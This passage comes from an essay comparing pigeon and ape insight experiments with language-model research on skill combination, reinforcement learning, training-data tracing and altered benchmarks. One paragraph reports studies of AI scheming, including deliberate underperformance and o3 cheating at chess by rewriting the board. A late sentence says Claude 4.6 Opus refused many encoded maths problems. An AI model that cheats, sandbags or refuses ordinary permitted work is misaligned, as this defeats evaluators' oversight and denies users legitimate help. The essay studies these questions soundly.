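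AlphaGo's record is almost the reverse of the pigeons'. It chose moves for what they would lead to, and some of those moves broke with centuries of human practice, but its skill did not carry over to a slightly changed version of the game. Halina concludes that AlphaGo lacked animal-like insight but showed transformational creativity, because it changed how people think about Go. The second conclusion depends on Boden's definition of a conceptual space. If the rules of Go define that space, AlphaGo only explored it. The objection that AlphaGo's skill was narrow applies much less to a language model, whose training covers almost every subject people write about.

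But a failure on changed materials can mislead. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) discusses a dispute over puzzles in which a model sees how one string of letters changes and has to change another string in the same way. Models matched or beat the average person until researchers shuffled the alphabet, which lowered their scores. Some took this as proof that the models had no general grasp of analogy. Others replied that the shuffled version required counting positions in the alphabet, which the models of the time did badly without running code.

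Millière and Rathkopf use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the mistake of treating every such failure as a lack of the ability being tested. The two-box test may invite this mistake, since the second box could have distracted the pigeons. Allowing for other causes need not excuse every failure, because those causes can be tested. For example, a model that fails only because it can't count should succeed when it can run code.

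They also object to mechanistic chauvinism, the assumption that a model lacks a real ability if it succeeds by a different method from ours. A model that only looked up memorized sums would not be competent at addition, but one that had learned a general method would be, even if no human adds that way. This matches the distinction between retrieval and generalization, although a single system can do both. In experiments on small networks that learned a form of arithmetic, memorized answers kept interfering for a while after a general method had formed.

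Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, give examples from animal research of both underestimating and overestimating abilities. Psychologists once concluded that dogs could not keep track of hidden objects, because they lost track of a reward that someone had moved inside a container. The dogs turned out to have been distracted by the container and to have tracked that instead. Clever Hans, a horse of the early 1900s, seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof, but was responding to unconscious cues from its owner. Voudouris and colleagues compare Hans to image-recognition programs that name objects very accurately until someone alters the picture in ways no person would notice.

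In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute worry mainly about crediting machines with too much. They compare research on AI "scheming", meaning the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that people did not intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. The chimpanzee Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. Nobody had worked out how often an ape that signed all day would produce an apt pair by chance, so this apparent case of recombination may have been a coincidence.

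The psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded every exchange between the chimpanzee Nim and his trainers. He found that the trainers were prompting Nim without realizing it, and that Nim's longest sequence was sixteen signs begging for an orange. Another chimpanzee, Washoe, signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, but an animal's best combination is poor evidence of a new performance unless someone also counts the useless ones.

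Summerfield and colleagues find similar faults in studies of scheming. In one widely cited experiment, researchers instructed a model to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous topics, and it did. The researchers presented this as a warning that models might hide their abilities, but it could equally show that models follow instructions. Other experiments gave a model two conflicting goals in a sinister story. Summerfield and colleagues suggest running the same conflict with an innocent story, in which the model has instructions to recommend one dessert but learns that another is better. If the model wavers just as often, its behaviour in the original experiments looked like scheming mostly because the story was sinister.

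They do not claim that scheming is impossible, and they accept some of the findings. They agree that OpenAI's model o3 was cheating when it tried to rewrite the board in 74 per cent of its chess games against a strong program. But they object to the same study counting merely unexpected moves as attempts to cheat, since those might just be bad moves.

Doubts that turned out to be right about chimpanzees need not be right about machines. Summerfield and colleagues partly acknowledge this limit to the comparison with apes when they remark that the first non-human to master language was an AI system. Researchers also have far better ways to settle the question for machines. Terrace could not raise Nim again with different trainers, but anyone with access to a model can run it thousands of times and change one sentence of its instructions. Researchers can also retrain a small enough model from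 the start and leave out one skill, as Epstein did with climbing.

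## Experiments that control what a language model learns

*Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) points out that the number of composite tasks grows exponentially, so learning each one from scratch is infeasible. Twenty skills make 190 pairs, 1,140 sets of three and 4,845 sets of four, or 160,000 sequences of four if order matters and skills can repeat. A very large training collection may well contain examples of every pair of twenty skills. But a hundred skills make about 75 million sets of five, and nobody will have written an example of most of them.

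In 2023, the computer scientists Sanjeev Arora and Anirudh Goyal built a theory around this kind of count. They argued that as a model gets better at predicting text, it must also get better at combining skills, including in combinations absent from its training text. The Skill-Mix test, from the same year, asked models to write a few sentences on a given topic using several randomly chosen language skills, such as metaphor. GPT-4 did reasonably well with five skills. But outsiders did not know what GPT-4 had been trained on, so they could only argue that its combinations were probably new. Epstein avoided this problem with pigeons by teaching them the skills himself, and researchers can do much the same with models small enough for them to train.

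### Skills taught separately

In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) built 40 templates that generate mathematics problems and based their tests on Boden's three types of creativity. To test combination, they used reinforcement learning to train a model on two skills separately, then gave it a problem that needed both. For example, the model practised finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and finding the roots of a polynomial, then had to find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials. The main model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, and each training run used 1,000 problems.

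The model's accuracy reached more than 69 per cent on many of the separate skills. On problems about rotated polygons, it rose by nearly 70 percentage points from 13 per cent. On the combined problems, it usually rose by about 6 points or less, and on the polynomial problem it did not improve.

Two of the combinations did better, gaining 7.5 and 15 points. For these, Sun and colleagues retrained the model with one of the two skills replaced by a similar one, and the gains shrank substantially. When they replaced both skills, the gains often disappeared or became losses. Epstein did something similar when he left climbing out of a pigeon's training, and the same reasoning lies behind removing hazardous data from a model's training.

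Training on familiar methods sometimes made the model less flexible. In one test, its success rate on matrix problems that called for an unconventional approach fell from 70 per cent to about 40 per cent after reinforcement learning on ordinary matrix problems. Wiley's baseball experts had a similar difficulty with word puzzles.

OMEGA is a weaker test of novelty than it looks because Qwen2.5 had already been pretrained on a great deal of text. Textbooks explain how to find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials, so pretraining may have included that combination of skills even though the reinforcement learning did not. OMEGA was also harder than the pigeons' test in that Sun and colleagues chose problems that a model could not solve by applying one skill and then the other, whereas a pigeon only had to push the box and then climb it.

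Training a model from scratch removes the doubt about what its pretraining included. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025), Chengshuai Zhao and colleagues did this with small models and strings of letters. The models learned to write out their steps as they applied simple transformations, such as moving every letter along the alphabet. They did well on problems like those in training, but mostly failed on new combinations of transformations, which were certainly absent from their training, and on strings of a different length. A little further training on the new kind of problem fixed these failures. But training on only a few string puzzles does little to encourage a model to learn anything general about combining steps.

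### Joining two facts without writing anything down

A model that has learned where a novelist was born, and which river runs through that town, may still fail to connect the two facts. Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Owain Evans studied this in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2025). They trained models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts, so the answers could not have been in the pretraining data. When both facts were invented and learned separately, the models could not combine them without writing out the intermediate step. They sometimes could when one fact was invented and the other was a real one from pretraining.

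The success with one real fact shows that models can combine facts silently. It also makes the failure harder to interpret, because facts learned in brief extra training may be stored differently from facts that appeared in many contexts during training. Balesni and colleagues warn that memorized answers can make a model look as if it is reasoning when it is not, and that an artificial set-up can hide a model's ability to reason.

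The experiment matters less for tasks in which the model can write down its reasoning. Once the model has written the name of the town, it only has to recall which river runs through that town. In this respect, written reasoning works like Epstein's automatic chaining.

### Finding new paths through a graph

In *Combinatorial Creativity*, Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues (2025) used a task with no single right answer. They built a graph in which points stood for concepts and labelled links for the relations between them, then trained models on individual links. In the test, a model had to produce a path between two concepts from memory, and the instructions could require the path to include some labels and avoid others. Maier's rats faced a slightly similar problem.

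The researchers scored novelty as

N = α₁ × h + α₂ × S

where h is the number of links in the path, S is how rare its labels are on average, and the two α's are weights. A path's utility was zero if it broke any of the requirements, and otherwise rose with the number of requirements it had to meet. The creativity score was novelty times utility, so a long and surprising path that used a forbidden label scored nothing.

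The models had about 1 million, 10 million or 100 million parameters, and larger ones scored better. The best 100-million-parameter models had around eight layers, while much shallower or deeper ones did worse. At all three sizes, the paths became less novel as the researchers added requirements.

Schapiro and colleagues conclude that this trade-off casts doubt on "the long-term creative potential" of language models in their current form. Results from models of at most 100 million parameters are weak evidence for such a broad conclusion. The researchers also describe the trade-off as characteristic of creativity algorithms in general, and if so, people presumably face it too. Their error analysis is more informative. The smallest models mostly failed by using points or links that did not exist. At 100 million parameters, these mistakes were much rarer, and nearly as many paths failed in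 other ways.

### Pass@k and what reinforcement learning adds

OMEGA used reinforcement learning to teach the parts. Researchers disagree more broadly about whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to solve problems it could not solve before, or only makes it more reliable on problems it already solved occasionally.

Most of the argument uses a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

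pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose that a test has two problems. A base model solves each of them in 2 per cent of attempts. After reinforcement learning, the model solves the first in 90 per cent of attempts and never solves the second. Averaged over the two problems, the scores are:

| Attempts allowed (k) | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 45% |
| 10 | 18% | 50% |
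| 100 | 87% | 50% |
| 256 | 99% | 50% |

The trained model is far more useful to someone who wants one answer, but beyond about 35 attempts the base model does better because it can occasionally solve both problems.

Researchers do not know p, so they generate n answers, count the c correct ones, and estimate pass@k as 1 − C(n−c, k) ÷ C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. If one of four answers is correct, the estimate for pass@2 is 1 − 3 ÷ 6, or 50 per cent.

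In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues found curves that crossed in this way for mathematics, programming and picture-based problems. They compared models of 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 mathematics problems for 450 steps. On those problems, pass@1 rose from 9.9 to 42.5 per cent, but pass@256 fell from 67.2 to 64.3 per cent. On the 30 problems of a 2024 competition, the base model solved 23 at least once, and a trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

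A base model could get some of these right by guessing, since only the final answer counts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind the model's correct answers to the hardest problems it solved. For 24 of 25 school-level problems, at least one correct answer came from valid reasoning. The same was true for five of six competition problems, after they excluded one unclear case. Guessing is also an unlikely explanation for the programming results, because a program has to pass a series of tests.

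They concluded that the trained models' abilities came from the base model and were limited by it. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written solutions, did raise the whole pass@k curve. That makes sense, because a stronger model can supply solutions the weaker one would almost never find.

Reinforcement learning has no such outside source, so the model has to produce a success before training can reinforce it. Köhler saw the same difficulty in the idea that an ape learns to use a stick by chance. In the 2,000-problem experiment, the model made eight attempts each time a problem came up. If it solves a problem once in 200 attempts on average, it has a 72 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts, but only about a 4 per cent chance in any batch of eight. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues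 that the problems which most need new reasoning give the model nothing to learn from.

It is odd to say that a model already had an ability because it succeeded once in 256 attempts. One of Epstein's pigeons reached the banana only after a long spell of aimless pushing, and we would not normally say it had the same ability as the birds that went straight there. A low success rate is more useful when something can check the answers automatically, as with computer programs, because a person can then generate hundreds and keep the one that works.

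Stronger, theoretical versions of the claim have a similar problem. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a proof that this kind of training makes no progress if the base model cannot generate any correct answer. However, a language model ordinarily gives every possible token at least a tiny probability, so hardly any answer is strictly impossible. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even picking tokens at random would eventually produce a correct solution. In practice, the model must produce correct answers often enough for the training to find them, and that depends on the budget as well as the model.

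### Longer training, and training on combinations

One reply is that the training was too short. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. The trained model beat the starting model over a wide range of k, including on some tasks where the starting model failed however many attempts it had. Liu and colleagues found the biggest improvements where the starting model was weakest, but Sun and colleagues found no such consistent pattern in OMEGA. On their hardest common-factor problems, accuracy stayed at 3 per cent even after they added more difficult problems to the training.

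*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) has evidence for both sides. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 29 school-level mathematics problems it had previously got wrong, but the base model could solve all 29 within 64 attempts. Short training had mostly taught the model to present its answers properly. Another 2,000 steps of training, though, raised accuracy from 30 to 41 per cent even under a marking scheme that ignored presentation. The 29 problems are weak evidence about the limits of training, since the base model already solved them in nearly a quarter of its attempts.

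Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, replied more directly by controlling the skills the model learned. They wrote 25 functions that change a string of letters. For example, one removes repeated neighbouring letters and another reverses the string, so applying them in that order turns "aabc" into "cba". Each function had a meaningless name such as func_16. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct first learned what every function did from examples that showed its name but not its definition. The researchers then divided the functions into two sets, trained the model with reinforcement learning on combinations of two functions from one set, and tested it on combinations from the other.

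After reinforcement learning on single functions only, the model was right about 90 per cent of the time on single functions, less than 25 per cent on pairs, and almost never on longer sequences. Training on pairs raised its accuracy on sequences of three from about 5 to 30 per cent, and on sequences of four from 1 to 15 per cent. Yuan and colleagues think this may explain OMEGA's result, because Sun and colleagues never rewarded the model for combining anything.

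Examples of correct combinations alone were not enough. For comparison, the researchers used rejection fine-tuning, in which the model attempted the same pairs and was then trained to predict its own correct answers as ordinary text. Its accuracy on sequences of three never exceeded 2.6 per cent. More than half of its mistakes came from ignoring the combination altogether, for instance by applying only one function. The model trained with reinforcement learning on pairs no longer made that mistake and mostly failed by getting a single function wrong.

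The pass@k curves also differed from those of Yue and colleagues. On single functions and pairs, the starting model caught up as the number of attempts, k, increased, but on sequences of five, the trained model's lead grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024. Yuan and colleagues infer that earlier studies missed new skills because they used problems the base models could already solve with enough attempts.

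That is probably part of the explanation, but it does not fit all of Yue's results. The base model failed to solve about a third of the 2,000 training problems even with 256 attempts, so it had plenty left to learn. Yet reinforcement learning on those same problems did not increase the number it could solve. Yuan's results may differ because the problems came in a range of lengths and shared a method, so success on short ones could teach the model how to do longer ones.

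Yuan's model had also practised combining functions, on 50,000 problems that each joined two of them, whereas Epstein's pigeons were not rewarded for combining pushing with climbing before their test. Yuan's experiment therefore shows that a model can extend a practised way of combining to new functions and longer sequences, which is different from making the first combination unaided.

### Where the dispute stood in late 2026

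In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) argues that we can't tell whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities without first measuring what the model can do. Qu separates whether the model can carry out each part of a solution from whether it ever produces a whole one, a distinction that a single accuracy score doesn't show.

Qu's experiment closely resembles Epstein's comparison of differently trained birds. One operation, F, moves the first digit of a five-digit string to the end. The other, G, adds three to the first digit, with 7, 8 and 9 becoming 0, 1 and 2. Applying F and then G to 41752 gives 17524 and then 47524. Each test problem required two to four operations and included both kinds. Qu trained three small models on different parts, gave them all the same reinforcement learning, and recorded how often a single attempt succeeded before and after it:

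| Taught before reinforcement learning | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 300 mixed examples | 0.3% → 17% | 0.1% → 23% | 0.5% → 40% |
| F and G separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 48% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, then 100 mixed examples | 6% → 45% | 55% → 98% | 5% → 31% |
| F and G, then 300 mixed examples | 75% → 99% | 96% → 99% | 19% → 87% |

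The models that had learned F and G separately could carry out each almost perfectly, yet two of the three learned nothing from reinforcement learning. They never produced a complete solution in testing, so the training probably had nothing to reward. The third, Gemma, also appeared unable to produce one, but according to its training logs, it could solve 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts before reinforcement learning. Those rare successes were apparently enough for it to start learning. Colin and Belpaeme's simulated pigeons had a similar advantage, because they sometimes reached the banana by trial and error.

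The models that were taught F and then trained on 300 mixed examples learned to use G inside longer solutions, but they still failed almost every time Qu asked them to do G alone. Epstein's first pigeons had similarly learned climbing and pecking as one routine. Failing at a component alone therefore doesn't prove that a model lacks it, because the model may have a skill that it uses only in a particular context.

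Two other studies also found that a model needs some examples of combination before reinforcement learning helps. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model had to solve a chain of small algebra problems, carrying each result forward. If its earlier training included chains of two, reinforcement learning extended this to chains of three to five. If it had seen no chains, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, even though the model had all the separate skills. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) used sequences of four string functions. A model trained directly with reinforcement learning stayed below 3 per cent, while one that first studied worked combinations reached about 40 per cent. Adding reinforcement learning then raised this to about 50 per cent.

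*Select and Improve* describes its result as in tension with Yuan's, but the two may be compatible. Yuan's starting model could already solve many pairs given enough attempts, so it would have earned some rewards from the beginning. The models in the other two studies had to learn from longer sequences, where chance successes are much rarer.

The best evidence that reinforcement learning can go beyond the base model comes from *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), first titled *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*. The researchers pretrained a model from scratch on an artificial grammar, in which a rule replaces a symbol with a longer string or turns the string back into the symbol. They knew everything in the pretraining data, which contained only the basic rules, and could check every step the model wrote. After reinforcement learning that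 rewarded only correct final answers, the model used valid shortcuts that were not among the basic rules. It also solved new problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with far more attempts.

Results on more ordinary problems are similar. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of mathematics problems so that solving the second required the answer to the first. A model with 4 billion parameters trained on these pairs reached 69 per cent accuracy on chains of three problems, compared with 40 per cent for one given the same kind of training on single problems. For models with 30 billion parameters, the figures were 78 and 58 per cent. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) finds that practice on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, but that practising those skills separately may not be enough for the combined tasks.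 Even several of the OMEGA researchers have changed their emphasis. In a later post, Sun, Cao and colleagues write that reinforcement learning can discover something new, "but only when trained wisely".

Yue and colleagues were right about the models they tested and about how heavily reinforcement learning depends on what the base model can do. But reinforcement learning now seems able to do more than draw out existing ability, unless "existing" includes solutions so rare that nobody would find them by sampling. Still, rewarding a model for combining its skills does not always teach it to do so. The model needs occasional successes to learn from, and a few hundred examples sometimes determine whether it learns.

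### How these experiments compare with the pigeons

Judged by the criteria from the animal experiments, the language-model studies are strong at controlling what the model learns but weaker at showing that the model chose the combination itself.

| Criterion | OMEGA's separate skills | Yuan's string functions | Qu's digit operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent from the training history | Only from the reinforcement learning | Yes for the named functions, though not for the idea of combining | Yes for the models taught F and G separately |
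| Succeeds before feedback could teach it | Mostly fails | Yes on longer sequences, after rewards for pairs | No |
| Fails without one component | Gains shrink when a skill is replaced | Yes, in a transfer test | Yes for F alone, but mixed examples can supply G |
| Selected for what it does | Partly: the model must find the method | No: the problem states the sequence | No: the problem states the sequence |
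| Survives changed materials | Not tested | Yes, on a number puzzle | Not tested |
| Reaches longer combinations | Not tested | Yes, with falling accuracy | Not tested separately |

In Yuan's main task, the problem specified which functions to apply and in what order, so the model had to learn to follow a plan but not to invent one. A pigeon in front of a box and a banana had no such instructions.

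The transfer test is better in this respect. Yuan and colleagues used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target, so the model has to choose operations for the result they will produce. For example, it can get 99 from 95, 14 and 18 by calculating 95 + 18 − 14. A model that had learned the basic skills of Countdown solved about 17 per cent of puzzles with three numbers. With added reinforcement learning on string functions, which are unrelated to arithmetic, it solved 35 per cent. A model that had practised combining string functions but hadn't learned the basic skills of Countdown failed completely. The comparison therefore tests both transfer to new materials and the effect of a missing component skill. With four numbers, though, even the best model solved only about 6 per cent.

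Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied what models learn from Countdown by drawing each solution as a tree of smaller calculations. After reinforcement learning, their models could solve problems with more numbers than those in training and produced tree shapes they had not seen. The models learned balanced solutions such as (a + b) × (c − d) before lopsided ones. Solutions that nest to the right, such as a − (b ÷ (c + d)), remained fragile even when they were no deeper than others. Counting correct answers would not reveal these differences, just as timing how long a pigeon takes to reach the banana does not reveal whether it climbed up facing the wrong way.

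### From small models to the strongest ones

Nearly all these experiments used models with between 1 million and 32 billion parameters, and researchers trained many of them for only a few hundred steps. Yue and colleagues left open whether more reinforcement learning would eventually take a model beyond what its base model can do. Companies train their strongest models for far longer and on many more kinds of task, so a failure in one of these experiments is weak evidence of what those models can do. OMEGA's tests of leading models, whose accuracy fell to near zero on the hardest problems, are also weak evidence because the models tested, such as o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, date from early 2025.

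Successes carry over better from small models to large ones, because they show what a training method can do. If reinforcement learning can build new combinations in a small model whose training history is fully known, there is no obvious reason it could not do so in a large one. Composition-RL found gains at every size from 4 to 30 billion parameters. But this does not show that a large model produced any particular answer that way, since it may have learned the whole solution from its pretraining data.

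The condition that Qu identified is probably easier for large models to meet. Their pretraining text includes millions of worked solutions in which people combine skills, so these models are more like Qu's models trained on mixed examples than those that practised F and G only separately. They should also solve new problems by chance more often, which gives reinforcement learning more successes to reinforce. This is less certain in fields where people rarely write down how the parts fit together. In those fields, a strong model could know every part and still never combine them.

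## Tracing a released model's answers to its training data

A released language model is more like a wild-caught crow than like one of Epstein's pigeons. Researchers can test it as often as they like, but it has already done nearly all its learning, and usually only the developer knows what it learned from. Many companies release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, without releasing the training text. In *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers tested the open-weight model Llama 2 on a substitute collection of text because the model's training text was unavailable. They found passages that the model reproduced, but could not confirm that it had been trained on them.

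A few developers, including the Allen Institute for AI with its OLMo models, publish their training data too. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a model with 32 billion parameters that writes out its reasoning, which researchers can trace back to the data. But the models with the best records are much less capable than the leading closed ones.

### Matching an answer against the training text

The simplest method takes a model's output and its training text, and counts how much of the output occurs there word for word. Researchers cut the output into overlapping sequences of n tokens, which they call n-grams, and work out what share never occurs in the training text. Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, illustrate this with single letters. Suppose that the training text consists of "hello" and "world", and the model writes "lloyd":

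| Length | Sequences in "lloyd" | New ones | Share that is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | l, l, o, y, d | y | 20% |
| 2 | ll, lo, oy, yd | oy, yd | 50% |
| 3 | llo, loy, oyd | loy, oyd | 67% |
| 4 | lloy, loyd | both | 100% |

Long sequences are nearly always new, so the share means little without a comparison. Merrill and colleagues compared Pythia-12B, a model whose training text is public, with text that people wrote after the developers had collected it:

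| Length in tokens | New in later human text | New in Pythia's text |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | 8% |
| 10 | 98% | 93% |
| 100 | 100% | 99% |

Pythia repeated long sequences a little more often than people did by coincidence, and many of the repeats were software licences and standard code. The share of sequences that are new also depends on settings a user can change. When the researchers made Pythia favour more likely words, only 71 per cent of its ten-token sequences were new.

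The choice of human text also matters. *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021) found that sequences of more than six words were new more often in the models' writing than in held-out text, which comes from the same source as the training text but was not used to train the models. Merrill and colleagues also found Pythia more original than held-out text, but a quarter of the held-out documents shared a run of 50 tokens with the training text. People hardly ever write the same 50 tokens by chance, so the held-out text probably contained copies of training text, which made Pythia look more original than it was. The 2021 comparison may have had the same flaw.

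Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built OLMoTrace, a tool that compares one answer at a time with the model's training data. It finds stretches of the answer that occur word for word in the 4.6 trillion training tokens, and keeps the long ones that contain unusual words. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch and ranks them by how closely their words match the question and answer.

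This takes about 4.5 seconds because the developers have already made a list of every position in the training data, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. To find the longest match for part of an answer, the program looks up where that part would go in the list. The best match has to be one of the two neighbouring entries.

In one example, an OLMo model solved a problem from a 2024 mathematics competition, and OLMoTrace found one line of the solution, a calculation that there are 210 ways to choose four things from ten, in the training data. The match doesn't show whether the model copied the line or applied a formula it had learned from other examples, because both would produce the same text. It also doesn't show that the rest of the solution was in the data. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the matching documents as causes of an answer.

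A more basic limitation is that counting word sequences measures the novelty of the wording rather than the idea. A model trained only on text from before 1750 could have assembled the sentence "The doctor should wash his hands before he delivers the baby" from common phrases, but as advice for preventing fever it would have been new. A current model might write that obstetricians must scrub their fingers ahead of every confinement. Few of those word sequences may occur in its training data, although the idea is standard in midwifery textbooks. Counting sequences would wrongly rate the second sentence as more original.

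Old content is even easier to disguise in code, because renaming variables doesn't change what the program does. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that renaming broke OLMoTrace's matches into short pieces that many documents shared, so the true source no longer ranked first.

Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Death of the Novel(ty)*, asked 26 professional writers to judge expressions in stories by people and by language models. An expression counted as creative if it was original, made sense and suited its context. About 91 per cent of the expressions in the quarter with the least familiar wording did not count as creative. That figure is high partly because the writers rated only 7 per cent of all the expressions they were given as original. But about a quarter of the creative expressions had more familiar wording than average,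 including "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers."

One remedy is to score quality as well. *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* (2025) takes the harmonic mean of quality and the share of new sequences, which is low if either is low. A story with a share of 0.9 and a quality of 0.1 scores 0.18. This penalizes nonsense but does not detect an old idea in new words.

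### Estimating which documents influenced an answer

A document can shape an answer without sharing any wording with it. The ideal way to find out would be to remove the document, train the model again, and see whether the answer became less probable. Nobody can afford to do this for millions of documents, so researchers estimate the result with influence functions:

influence of document d on answer a = g(a)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × g(d)

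Here g(a) lists how quickly the model's error on the answer changes with each parameter, and g(d) does the same for the document. If the adjustments that make the document more probable also make the answer more probable, the influence is positive. H describes how sharply the average training error curves around the model's final parameters, and its inverse gives more weight to adjustments that would barely raise that error. Given a model, an answer and a set of training documents, the method ranks the documents by influence.

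Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied this to two models from Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They gave each model 40 factual questions and 40 simple math questions, such as calculating (7 − 4) × 7 or finding the slope of a line through two points. For each question, they ranked 5 million pieces of pretraining text and looked for the answer in the top 500.

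They found it for 55 per cent of the smaller model's factual questions and 30 per cent of the larger model's. For the mathematical questions, the figures were 7.4 per cent and zero. The influential documents for mathematics more often showed how to do the calculation. For the slope questions, these documents included code that calculates the slope from any two points. A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, even when the numbers differed, which was not true of most factual questions.

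This looks more like generalization to a near case than retrieval. Ruis and colleagues also checked whether the answers were missing from their sample, and for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions they found steps of the answer in documents that had not ranked highly. But the sample was a small part of the pretraining data, so the models may have relied on rare documents outside it. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely for such simple sums, but they accept that models sometimes retrieve memorized answers.

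They also left out the data from later training. *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) applied influence functions to that data and found that examples helped across subjects, especially hard mathematics and easy programming examples. Someone who searched only the mathematical data for the source of a mathematical skill could therefore miss it.

All these findings depend on the estimates being right. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested the estimates in *Under the Influence*, using models small enough to train twice. They trained one model on the whole training text and another on the same text without the sentences containing a particular kind of grammar or a particular fact. If only the first model learned that grammar or fact, the removed sentences must have mattered, and a good method should rank them highly.

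The accuracy of the estimates depended on the item. For constructions such as "there are few cars", up to 86 per cent of the ten highest-ranked sentences were of the right kind. For sentences such as "the boy hurt himself", at most 30 per cent were, although a search for shared words found the right kind every time. For facts, at most 35 per cent were. With the model trained on Wikipedia, most of the top sentences mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris but not France.

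Sindlinger and colleagues criticize earlier studies, including that of Ruis and colleagues, for not verifying that influential documents had the relevant properties. This seems slightly harsh, because Ruis and colleagues did search the top documents for answers. They also showed, in a smaller experiment, that removing influential examples from a model's later training hurt it more than removing random ones. But if the method often misses documents that state a fact, failing to find an answer among the top documents is only weak evidence that the model did not learn the answer from a document. The contrast between facts and mathematics is more reliable, unless the method is even worse at finding documents that contain sums than documents that state facts.

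Removing the sentences about a fact from the training data also had surprisingly little effect. With Wikipedia, accuracy on the facts that the text supported fell only from 20.5 to 17.3 per cent. The filter may have missed some sentences, or the models may have inferred the facts from related text. Either way, a model can apparently answer a question about a fact correctly even after researchers have removed the obvious sources.

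Repeated facts can also be hard to trace. If ten documents state the same fact, removing any one of them changes very little, so each may get a low score even though the model learned the fact from them together. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) used invented facts, which a model could have learned only from the documents that stated them, and found that redundancy and distracting documents both made the sources harder to identify. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) also cites several studies in which the estimates only weakly matched the actual effects of removing the data or changing how much it counted.

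### Changing the task but keeping its logic

Researchers can also test for memorization without examining the training data. They take questions that a model answers correctly, change details that should not matter, and measure how far accuracy falls. A model that has only memorized the published questions should fail the altered ones.

Many tests of this kind swap the names and numbers in school mathematics problems. In *GSM-SEM*, Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026) instead kept the numbers and changed the story, so that a problem about a spreading plague became one about a rumour. All 14 models they tested did worse. GPT-5, on its medium reasoning setting, lost 2.6 percentage points, compared with 0.1 when the researchers only paraphrased the problems. When they changed the story in problems that already had other alterations, such as irrelevant details, GPT-5 lost 9.1 points.

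Part of the drop comes from how they chose the problems. They first gave the altered versions to three other models and discarded many that all three solved. Under the strictest setting, where they discarded all of these, scores fell by about 28 per cent on average. Removing the easy questions makes a test harder even for a model that has memorized nothing.

Selection matters even more in *Can LLMs Reason About Runtime Behavior?* (2026), which tested whether models can work out what a program does when it runs. GPT-5.4 got all 58 original tasks right but only 43.1 per cent of the altered ones. However, the researchers had searched for alterations that made GPT-5.4 fail and found them for 33 tasks, so the 43.1 per cent is just the other 25. The scores of two models not used in the search are better evidence. Gemma4-31B fell from 48.3 to 24.1 per cent and GPT-OSS-20B from 46.6 to 24.1, though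 the altered tasks may simply have been harder.

An altered task can also require skills unrelated to the ability being tested. Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, point out that when a model fails after the numbers change, we cannot tell whether its reasoning or its arithmetic was at fault. They therefore kept the mathematics of competition problems the same but disguised the text, for example by reversing the word order or writing the letters in a zigzag, and told the models how to decode it. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro coped well. Claude 4.6 Opus refused many of the problems, and the open-weight models lost up to 54 per cent of their accuracy on average.

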